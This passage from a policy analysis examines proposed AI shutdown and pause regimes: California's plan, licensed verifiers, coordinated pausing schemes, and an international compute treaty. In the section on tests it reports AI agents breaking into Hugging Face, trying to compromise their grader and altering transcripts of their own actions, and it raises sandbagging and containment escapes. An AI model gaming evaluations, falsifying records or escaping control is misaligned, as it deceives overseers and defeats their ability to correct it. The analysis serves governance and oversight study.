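A useful test is how likely the harm is to happen before a judge could stop it. Suppose a hearing takes two days, switching the model off for that time costs $50 million, and the shutdown would prevent a $1 billion loss. Acting before the hearing is worthwhile if the chance of the loss *during those two days* is above 5%, since 5% of $1 billion is $50 million.

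- If there is a 10% chance of an attack in the next two days, acting first saves $100 million on average, twice what it costs.
- If there is a 50% chance of an attack at some point in the next year, spread evenly, the chance in any two days is only about 0.3%. Acting first saves about $3 million on average, so officials should go to the judge.

The second danger is five times as likely to happen eventually, and the state should do something about it. But it isn't imminent, so officials have time to show their evidence to a judge before acting.

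Even a careful definition of "imminent" might not limit the state much. According to UA.News, a catastrophic threat must be imminent, but a loss of human control need only be a serious risk. If the legislation keeps that wording, officials could avoid the imminence requirement by describing a danger as a loss of control.

The second ground would probably cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but the first probably would not. Baker Botts noted in early November that no incident disclosed by leading developers had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The June jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 is harder to classify. Anthropic declined to withdraw the model, so officials could say that the developer would not contain the danger, but the verbal evidence Anthropic received that day would hardly count as compelling.

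### Evidence from outside the company

Officials cannot meet a high standard of evidence if only the developer knows what its model is doing. The plan therefore relies on *independent verification organisations*, which the state would license. The state would set basic standards, and the verifiers would turn these into tests to apply throughout a model's training, development and use. The verifiers would have enough access to run these tests properly and would give state regulators their unredacted findings.

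Two laws that Newsom signed in 2026 provide part of this system. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, creates the framework for independent verification organisations. According to an analysis written for a California Assembly committee while lawmakers were still debating the bill, a commission would publish minimum standards for checking whether an AI system meets California law, and advanced standards for checking whether it does substantially better. The commission would designate the best-qualified auditors as verification organisations, which the analysis calls "effectively super-auditors". AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

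Both laws were among the first AI measures of the year to reach Newsom. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that he had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. But neither law requires developers to use a verifier, so they can choose not to hire one until the legislature adds that requirement.

The plan would also bring evidence to the state sooner by cutting the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. Its 24-hour limit for imminent threats is less of a change, because SB 53 already has one. The definition of a reportable incident matters more than either deadline, because companies don't have to report incidents that fall outside it. As Jefferson Public Radio explains, SB 53 covers only incidents that involve deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe, which probably excludes most of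 the hacking incidents of 2026. Newsom had asked for recommendations on covering a range of loss-of-control incidents, and the plan would expand reporting.

People who work for developers can sometimes warn the state before a verifier notices a problem. SB 53 already protects certain employees who report dangers, and the plan would extend that protection to contractors and former employees. Contractors sometimes run the tests in which things go wrong, as an outside tester did when Claude models reached real computer systems. Former employees may be the most willing to talk, but their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

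### Can the verifiers stay independent?

Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will want to keep working with them, according to CalMatters. METR depends on access to these laboratories, so Saurous had little to gain by admitting the problem.

Auditors under soft pressure can still find serious problems. METR and Redwood Research reported serious weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system in October, even though OpenAI had chosen to give them access. The pressure is more likely to affect how an auditor handles a doubtful result, such as how firmly they word it or how soon they report it. An auditor might send the result to the state that night or first spend another week discussing it with the company, and in an emergency that delay could matter most.

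Under the plan, the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that is no longer independent enough. This should deter outright collusion, but a regulator would struggle to prove that a report was slightly too lenient. It would be better for state officials to assign verifiers to developers, so that a verifier doesn't lose its next contract by upsetting a client. The plan only suggests that the state consider this. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI points out in *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026) that the plan leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers.

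The plan suggests that AI companies would pay their auditors, since it recommends a surcharge on those fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. Companies could pay without gaining much influence if the money went into a common fund and the state chose the verifier. If a developer both pays and chooses the verifier, licensing will probably not remove the pressure that Saurous described.

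There may also be too few good verifiers. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If only two or three organisations can test the most advanced models, the state will hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence, and the same people will repeatedly test a developer's models.

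### When the state holds the evidence

SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of the risk from models used internally, and employees' warnings from California's public-records law, according to a California Legislature summary. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only annual reports that combine incidents and omit the companies' names. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, as it was for the method behind the June jailbreak. But if the same rules cover the findings verifiers send to the state, the public will have no way to check whether a shutdown was justified.

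CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, which has since changed its name, stopped publishing its research on AI models in 2026, and Congress began asking why in August. The White House then asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials quoted in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Critics worry that this could lead the centre to change or tone down its findings to suit the industry. A governor who wanted to look tough could just as easily publish only the worst findings.

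California also has a stake in some of the evidence, because its attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. A developer that expects its reports to reach the state's lawyers may write them very carefully.

Under the plan, the state, the verifier and the developer would all know what the tests had found. The legislation could also require the state to give the developer and the reviewing judge the full evidence behind an order, and to keep a copy with a second verifier. A public summary could follow the repair. A verifier would need protection if it disagreed with the state in court, because the state issues its licence.

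### One state's reach

California has more power over AI than most countries do, because some of the largest developers are based there. An order to OpenAI or Anthropic could reach the people who run the models, wherever their customers are. A developer based elsewhere might comply by cutting off only its users in California, which would do very little to stop an agent from attacking computers in Ohio, for example.

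The plan also concedes that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Open-weight copies are hard to disable too. Even a perfectly drafted state law would therefore work best against hosted models from companies with a large presence in California.

Other states may adopt California's approach. Illinois and New York already have laws similar to SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), argues that California's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. If other states adopted the same standards and recognised the same verifiers, a developer would face one set of tests instead of several. The states would still need to agree on who could order a shutdown, or a company might receive conflicting orders.

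Congress could also take the power away. A bipartisan House draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These disclosures, evaluations and reports are the main sources of evidence for California's shutdown power, so the state could keep the legal right to issue an order but lose much of the information it needs to justify one.

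### A cap on AI that builds AI

The plan's most unusual power would let California limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design more capable successors without human input. The fear is that each generation would build the next one faster than people could check it. The state could use this power even if no accident had happened and no model had misbehaved.

The state would hold a standby power to cap automated AI research once that research created a material risk of catastrophe. Until then, developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and verifiers would give first priority to monitoring steps towards self-improvement. This warning trigger is more useful than the shutdown order for a danger that builds slowly. The cap would also stop much less work than a complete pause, because human researchers could carry on.

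The trigger still needs a numerical threshold, or at least a published test. Computing power is a reasonable starting measure because a verifier can check it against a data centre's records, but it is imperfect because a more efficient agent can do more research with the same chips. A developer might also classify automated research as ordinary software work, much as Anthropic must decide which projects count as safety research under its own 14-day rule.

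AI Special Session objects to the delay in its campaign page *Newsom* and wants lawmakers to impose a cap now, arguing that "by the time the danger is clear it may be too late". The criticism is fair for any standby power, because officials under pressure from a large local industry may never use it. However, the state doesn't yet have the disclosures it needs to choose a sensible limit. A reasonable compromise would be to collect the figures for a few months and require officials to decide by a fixed date whether to impose a cap, and to publish their reasons.

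Amodei has suggested a simpler rule for federal law. Developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build a more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Nobody would have to measure the danger first, and everyone would know when the wait ended. But a developer could resume after 90 days even if the model was dangerous. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

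### Support and opposition

Most of the published praise comes from a list that the governor's own office compiled, so it isn't a fair sample. Bullock had expected the kill switch to be "kind of silly" but was pleasantly surprised by what the state wrote about emergency powers. He warned, however, that much of the incident reporting would depend on the legal wording. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes auditing of advanced AI, liked the combination of state standards and independent checks. It also agreed that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to bring a developer under the rules, whatever its revenue. That would avoid the gap in the AI Kill Switch Act for companies whose newest models have not earned anything yet.

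Some supporters have a stake in the outcome. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813, called the plan "a detailed roadmap" for independent oversight. He may well be right, but the plan would also create demand for the organisations Fathom has been promoting. Freedman acknowledged that people would disagree over logistics, timing, costs and the powers of the states.

Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, said the company was encouraged by progress on issues such as independent evaluation. In his published comment, he did not endorse letting an official switch off a model before a judge has ruled. That power would conflict with Anthropic's own proposal.

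Business groups made the broader case against such rules in 2025, when the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, opposed SB 53. The Chamber of Progress complained that developers would spend their time on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. The break-ins of 2026 have weakened that argument, but continuous testing will be a real cost for even careful developers. Other critics want the plan to cover more. It deals only with catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health, though the experts who helped write it argue that a system of trained auditors could later test for these too.

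### The draft legislation

On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation, and he asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. He said the work would otherwise take another five or six months, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026).

That timetable looks unrealistic. The old legislature's session ended on 30 November, and all unfinished bills lapsed. The new legislature meets for about two hours on 7 December, then breaks until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Newsom could call a special session, in which a law could take effect immediately, but the legislative expert Chris Micheli says this is unlikely in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026).

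On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name the lawmakers, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development and that McNerney has proposed safety standards with mandatory evaluations. Newsom also planned an executive order for the following week so that agencies could begin their administrative work before the bills passed, but the power to shut down a model needs a law. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority", and he calls the plan a starting point, so the details may change.

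## Proposals for AI developers to pause together

California's plan would let officials stop one developer while its competitors carried on. Developers could avoid that problem by agreeing in advance to stop together. The idea goes back to September 2023, when Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published *Coordinated Pausing*. The paper proposed that developers stop only when a test found something dangerous, whereas the open letter of that March had asked every laboratory to stop at once.

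### From a failed test to a restart

Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. A model "fails" if it shows such a capability.
2. Its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already on sale, and stops publishing related research.
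3. The developer, an auditor or a regulator tells the other developers, who pause the same kinds of work.
4. The developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, works out why it failed and builds safeguards.
5. Work resumes when the developers reach a safety threshold.

The safety threshold for restarting could be stricter than the threshold that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests. This is a sensible restart rule, because a developer could otherwise adjust a model just enough to pass the test it had failed. But Alaga and Schuett don't specify either threshold, or say which models count as similar.

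The second gap would have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI suspected that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. If Mythos 5 counted as similar to Astra, Anthropic would have had to restrict a model that companies were using to defend themselves. Otherwise, the scheme might have stopped very little outside OpenAI.

The scheme comes in four versions:

| Version | What holds developers to it | Who checks | Who decides on a restart |
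|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with penalties | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | Law | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett think the law should eventually require pausing, but they find the mutual auditor especially promising until then. Developers would not have to trust competitors' reports or discuss their plans with each other. But the auditor would have power over billions of dollars of other companies' revenue. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, the group now called METR.

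They also name several practical obstacles. A developer could break a contract and pay the penalty. It could train a model to pass the tests without making it safer, or release a different version from the one the auditor tested. During a pause, developers might keep improving their methods by working on small models or doing safety work that also makes models more capable. Capabilities could then jump suddenly when the pause ended.

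Competitors could misuse the trigger too. A leading developer might report a false danger to hold the others back, and one that was behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett would rely on transparent tests and whistleblowers to prevent this. Allowing only the auditor to start a joint pause would also help.

### Tripwires and conditional pauses

Companies have since adopted parts of the scheme, but mostly for their own models. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, describes their policies as *if-then commitments*. If a model has a certain capability, which he calls a *tripwire*, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, delaying release or training if necessary. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed policies of this kind.

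A good tripwire, for Karnofsky, marks a plausible threat that could cause enormous damage, with at least a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The safeguards must also be difficult to build, because a developer should simply install easy ones straight away. The capability should be specific enough to test, and it might appear fairly soon. He suggests six:

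- guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a state with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much cheaper for each person it persuades
- greatly strengthening the hacking operations of a state with moderate resources
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable, unknown software flaws
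- automating AI research or greatly speeding it up

OpenAI's Critical level for hacking is close to the fifth tripwire. The company followed the if-then pattern with Astra, except that it judged both the capability and the safeguards itself.

A *conditional pause* starts only when a tripwire is crossed. It is easier to agree on than an immediate stop because nobody has to give up anything today. It also lets safety researchers study the powerful model itself, whereas an earlier stop would leave them with weaker ones. However, developers may miss the danger or hide it, and a test that finds it late may leave little time to prevent harm.

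### How much a test can prove

Karnofsky warned that easy tests of dangerous capabilities would stop being useful as models improved. A low score used to be reassuring, because a model that could not answer basic questions about biological weapons could hardly help someone build one. Once every new model gets nearly everything right, developers can't use high scores to tell a slightly dangerous model from an extremely dangerous one.

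Developers seem to have reached that stage for hacking. They can learn little from easy tests about a model that outperforms most human experts. OpenAI took more than three weeks to publish a conclusion about Astra. In a joint scheme, its competitors would have had to decide whether to stop work for that long based on a suspicion.

Karnofsky proposes a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run within about a year. For example, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. If the model succeeded, no practical test could then show it was safe, so the developer should assume it may well be dangerous. Such tests are slow and expensive, so a developer in a hurry will be reluctant to run them. An agreement would therefore have to specify who runs them and who pays for them.

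A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that they altered the transcripts of their own actions to trick the grader. The agents seem to have been trying to raise their scores, but the greater concern for a pause scheme is a model that deliberately scores low to avoid restrictions. The July incident isn't evidence that any model has done this, but it suggests that capable models can act on what they know about how people will judge them.

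Test results are therefore more useful for starting a pause than for ending one. A high score on a dangerous task is usually good evidence of danger, although a model could get one by stealing the answers, as the July agents apparently tried to do. A low score is much weaker evidence of safety. Anthropic's pre-release audits missed serious misalignment, so an auditor should not end a pause on test scores alone. The auditor should also consider the safeguards, the records of what the model did, and what happened when people tried to break the containment.

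The list of triggers should include behaviour as well as test scores. OpenAI learned more from its agents' escapes in July and September than it would have from another score on the same tests. Even a long list will leave some cases unclear. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that experts said the attack needed an impractical amount of computing power, but that cryptographers were worried enough to form an emergency review group. Karnofsky's fifth tripwire covers flaws in software, so it is unclear whether a weakness in the underlying mathematics would count.

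### A hypothetical example with two developers

Even with perfect tests, a developer has to expect its competitors to stop too. Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to pause without knowing what the other will do. These hypothetical numbers describe how good each outcome is for them, including their share of the danger:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
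| **A continues** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Let *q* be the chance that B pauses. If A pauses, it gets 4*q* on average. If A continues, it gets 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*. Pausing is at least as good when

4*q* ≥ 1 + 2*q*, so *q* ≥ ½.

Both developers prefer a joint pause to winning alone, but each should stop only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. If both doubt this, both continue, and each gets a payoff of 1 instead of the 4 it would get from a joint pause. A public promise can help because neither developer has a reason to break it once it believes the other will pause.

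Let the prize for continuing alone be *T* instead of 3. Pausing is then worthwhile for A when *q* is at least 1 / (5 − *T*). With a prize of 3.5, B must be about 67% likely to pause, and with a prize of 4, B must be certain to pause. With a prize of 6, each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among the laboratories in July. A promise to pause is no longer enough, because each developer gains by breaking it.

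Verification can restore the agreement. Suppose the prize is 6, but an independent verifier has a chance *d* of catching a secret training run early enough for the paused developer to resume, which leaves both with 1. Cheating on a paused competitor is then worth 6(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 6 − 5*d*, on average, which is less than 4 when *d* is above 40%. The verifier can miss some secret runs, but catching one after the new model is finished is too late, because the competitor has already lost.

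If cheating has a 60% chance of being detected, it is worth 3, as in the original example. A developer that pauses alone now gets 0.6 on average instead of 0, because it will probably find out in time that the other is cheating. A should therefore pause if B is at least about 29% likely to pause.

The agreement becomes more fragile with more developers. Suppose A has four competitors that decide independently, and the pause fails for everyone if any one of them continues. In the original example, each competitor must then be about 84% likely to pause for there to be a 50% chance that all four do. This is a reason to start with the few developers that could do the dangerous work, and to verify what they do, before trying to sign up the whole industry.

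### The same rule can have different effects

A rule can bind every developer equally and still favour one of them. Suppose developer A's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and developer B's scores 90. If both stop training for six months, A stays ahead and can keep selling the better product. If the rule instead caps capability at 100, B can catch up while A waits. A will prefer the freeze on training and B will prefer the cap, even if both are equally worried about safety.

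Which developers a pause hurts also depends on the kind of work it stops. A ban on training hurts a developer that is about to start a large run, while a ban on releases hurts one with a finished model it hasn't released. Alaga and Schuett point out that developers who have neglected safety can use a pause to catch up on it. That is good for the public, but it may annoy a competitor that has already paid for the same work.

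In November, OpenAI proposed limits on how far an AI system's intelligence may exceed that of people. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before crossing each threshold. OpenAI also wanted common standards so that companies taking longer over security don't lose ground to faster ones, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. These thresholds would work more like a series of caps than a freeze. The leading developer would reach each threshold first and have to work out what safeguards are good enough, and other developers might be able to copy those safeguards.

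No rule will affect every developer equally. An agreement should at least apply to capabilities rather than named companies, and should not let a competitor choose when the pause starts. It would also be fairer if developers agreed on the kind of pause before anyone knows who will be ahead when it happens.

### The calls for a joint slowdown in 2026

The first call of the year came in June, when Clark and Favaro of Anthropic published a post asking for a verifiable option to pause. They wanted time for "societal structures and alignment research" to keep up, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group, rejected the premise, having published research disputing that self-improving software would become an all-powerful autonomous system. Anthropic promised to discuss coordination with policymakers and other developers in the following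 months, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company released Claude Fable 5 five days after the post.

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter followed on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to stop. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to change the pace immediately. That made the letter easier to sign, and it gave developers no new obligations.

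Amodei went further in his 12 September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to spend enough time testing and safeguarding their best models before releasing them or using them to train successors, but he did not want a moratorium. His plan began with outside evaluators working inside each company, with offices, access badges and laptops. The leading companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. Talks with authoritarian governments would be the hardest part.

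The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They did not all endorse the same plan. Altman promised to match Anthropic's evaluators but said OpenAI need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Amodei had asked for such an exemption so that competitors could discuss joint limits. The companies had no common trigger for stopping and no date on which any of them would stop.

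By 30 November, Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". His proposals included risk assessments before each new training run, before a company uses a model internally and before release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He had moved from a pausing agreement towards required pausing, in the terms of the 2023 scheme. This shift makes sense in the two-developer example if the gain from continuing alone has become too large for promises to work.

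### Competition law

US and EU law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. A joint promise to slow AI development could look like such an agreement, even if the developers' motives are good. Alaga and Schuett warned in 2023 that American courts might not accept public safety as a defence.

Eight days after Amodei's essay, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development. They rely on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need an exemption and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one.

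AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption from antitrust law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the combination to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work doesn't need an exemption because the law already allows it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any laboratory that has a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these responses.

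Kanter is probably right about sharing technical warnings. In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to violate antitrust law. Telling other developers about a dangerous test result is similar. But a joint pause would require competitors to agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, and the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether they may.

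The mutual auditor helps because each developer makes its own agreement with the auditor and never has to discuss its plans with a competitor. This may not be enough if a court sees the auditor as a go-between for one joint agreement. Developers could instead ask the Justice Department to review a specific scheme before they start, which would be quicker than passing a new law in Congress. Alaga and Schuett also suggest the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies that cooperate under government supervision. Officials used it during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance in the autumn, but in mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether a slowdown needs special protection.

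### What the companies have agreed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to a common set of commitments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. They promised to monitor their models internally, have a team check that the monitoring works, use outside auditors, and have a board committee review the audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism.

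At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and set up the internal team by the end of the year. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These dates make the accord easier to check, but the published commitments don't specify any test result for one company's model that would make another company stop.

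So the industry is still at the first of the four versions, voluntary pausing, but it has some of the parts needed for a stronger one. Anthropic and OpenAI each paused work on its own in 2026, and both have promised to let evaluators work inside the company. In September the laboratories were also discussing a new safety body, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). If the accord's auditors could warn one another about a failed test, and the companies agreed to stop when warned, the result would be close to the mutual-auditor version.

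### Cartels, small companies and rivals abroad

The American Conservative argues that Amodei's proposals would create an AI cartel and burden new companies with costs that only established ones can afford. White House adviser David Sacks likewise called the November plan "regulatory capture". These criticisms have some merit. Developers spend enormous sums on each new model, so the leading ones could profit from a joint pause by saving that money while still selling their current models.

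Supporters can reply that the rules would apply only to the most capable models, so smaller developers could keep working and might catch up. That is a good answer for a short pause that an auditor starts because of a specific danger, but it is less convincing for a general limit on progress, which companies could extend for their own benefit. Exempting small developers also has a drawback, because AI safety advocates worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify. A rule based on capability would cover such a model only once it became dangerous, though testing it would still cost its developer money.

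The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, and notes that Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. Both facts are reasons for someone other than the developers to choose the auditor and set the thresholds, though neither makes the tripwires wrong.

The other common objection is that a pause would help Chinese developers. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought this concern was exaggerated. They expected that pauses would be too short for Chinese companies to catch up, that US export controls would limit those companies' supply of advanced chips, and that fear of the Communist Party would make them less interested in frontier models. The last reason now looks weak, because by June 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the demonstration at the centre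 of the dispute over Fable 5.

Amodei makes a different argument, that slowing AI from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make it much safer. This is plausible if the American lead is several months and the slowdown shortens it by a few weeks, but doubtful if the slowdowns add up or the lead shrinks for other reasons. American developers could probably pause together for several weeks without losing their lead. For a year-long pause, Chinese developers would have to stop too, which would require the American and Chinese governments to agree.

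## Proposed international limits on AI and how they would end

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would have to give each side proof that the other had stopped. The most detailed plan for this is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It sets out a full treaty in 15 articles, with a commentary on each. The treaty is meant to delay, possibly for decades, AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That is much broader than an emergency pause, but the plan has to cover the same issues of evidence and restarting, and parts of it could be used for a short pause.

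### What the draft would limit

The main limit is on the amount of computation in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. The draft sets these rules:

- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer can train freely.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
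- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.
- For models that already exist, further training above 10²³ FLOP is banned.

The upper limit is low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the state of the art in 2025. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they chose a cautious limit on computation. People could keep using existing models.

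Inspectors can enforce such a limit only if they know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to bring every large cluster of AI chips into a declared and monitored facility. A cluster counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and the agreement's governing council could cap how many are made each year.

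The draft also bans some research, which is probably its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. Models would therefore keep improving under a fixed computation limit, and monitors would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. The ban covers more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue. This distinction would cause much the same trouble as the definitions in the US virus-research rules, because a better way to train a medical model may well work for a general-purpose one.

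### Who could change the limits

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Other countries could sign the agreement and suggest amendments but would have no vote unless the Council admitted them. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work and propose technical changes, which either Council member could veto.

In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body could immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. This amounts to an emergency pause, and a fairly good one, because it has a short time limit and extending it takes more authority than starting it. By contrast, one official can keep renewing the World Health Organization's emergency recommendations. But either the United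 States or China could end the measure by refusing to extend it, even if the danger remained. Either might also be able to veto it during the first 30 days, because another clause gives each a veto over the Technical Body's decisions.

The Technical Body could separately pause an approved training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring showed worrying capabilities. The pause would have no time limit and would continue until the Technical Body "deems it safe" to proceed, with no published standard for deciding.

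These rules treat the United States and China equally, but not other countries. A French developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for a medium-sized run, while France would have no say over a run in California. Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council reflects who leads in AI and keeps the agreement flexible. That may be realistic, but the arrangement gives other countries a reason not to join.

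Under the draft, signatories would first use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out or cheat. As a last resort, they could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of any country trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had signed. A signatory that attacked would have to announce the conditions on which it would stop, which is stricter than the draft's rules for ending the agreement itself.

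### What each side could check

Much depends on which of these promises outsiders can check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* grades the methods by technical readiness. A high grade means no technological obstacle remains, a medium grade means real-world use would take significant effort, and a low grade means there is no working prototype or important details are undefined. The grades don't measure whether a government would allow the method.

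| What a government wants to know | How it could check | Readiness | What it would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the big data centres are | Satellite images, power use, inspections | High | Very little for sites with 10,000 or more chips |
| Where the small clusters are | Sales records, local police, whistleblowers | High for tracking shipments | That the other government searched honestly |
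| Whether declared chips are training a banned model | Inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements | High at the data centre, low for controls inside chips | That sensitive military sites with lighter monitoring follow the rules |
| What existing models are doing | Software that monitors their use | Low | Most of it, including whether agents are doing banned AI research |
| Whether scientists are doing banned research | Interviews, employment records, auditors inside companies | High for tracking people, medium for monitoring research | What a small group does on ordinary computers |

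The table suggests that monitoring could work well for large training runs but poorly for nearly everything else. A run that needs 100,000 chips also needs a huge building and a great deal of electricity, while a few researchers can work on a new idea without either. The use of existing models is a growing problem too, because Scher and colleagues assumed when they designed their monitoring in 2025 that models could not yet contribute much to AI research.

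The draft provides *challenge inspections* for suspicious sites. The host country must open the site within 24 hours, but no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Each inspection also needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory, the kind of veto the Soviet Union wanted in the 1958 test-ban talks. If an inspection were vetoed, each government would have to rely on its own satellites, spies and informants. The draft protects these sources by forbidding countries to interfere with such monitoring and by offering asylum to whistleblowers. A better rule would stop a country from voting on an inspection of its own territory.

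### Chips that need permission to run

Inspectors would have less to do if the chips themselves enforced the limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of this called a "Compute Pause Button". Its most useful part for an emergency is *offline licensing*. Each chip receives a licence for a certain number of calculations. When these run out, the chip shuts down or slows severely until its owner obtains another licence. The regulator can impose a pause by refusing to issue new licences, even on chips with no internet connection.

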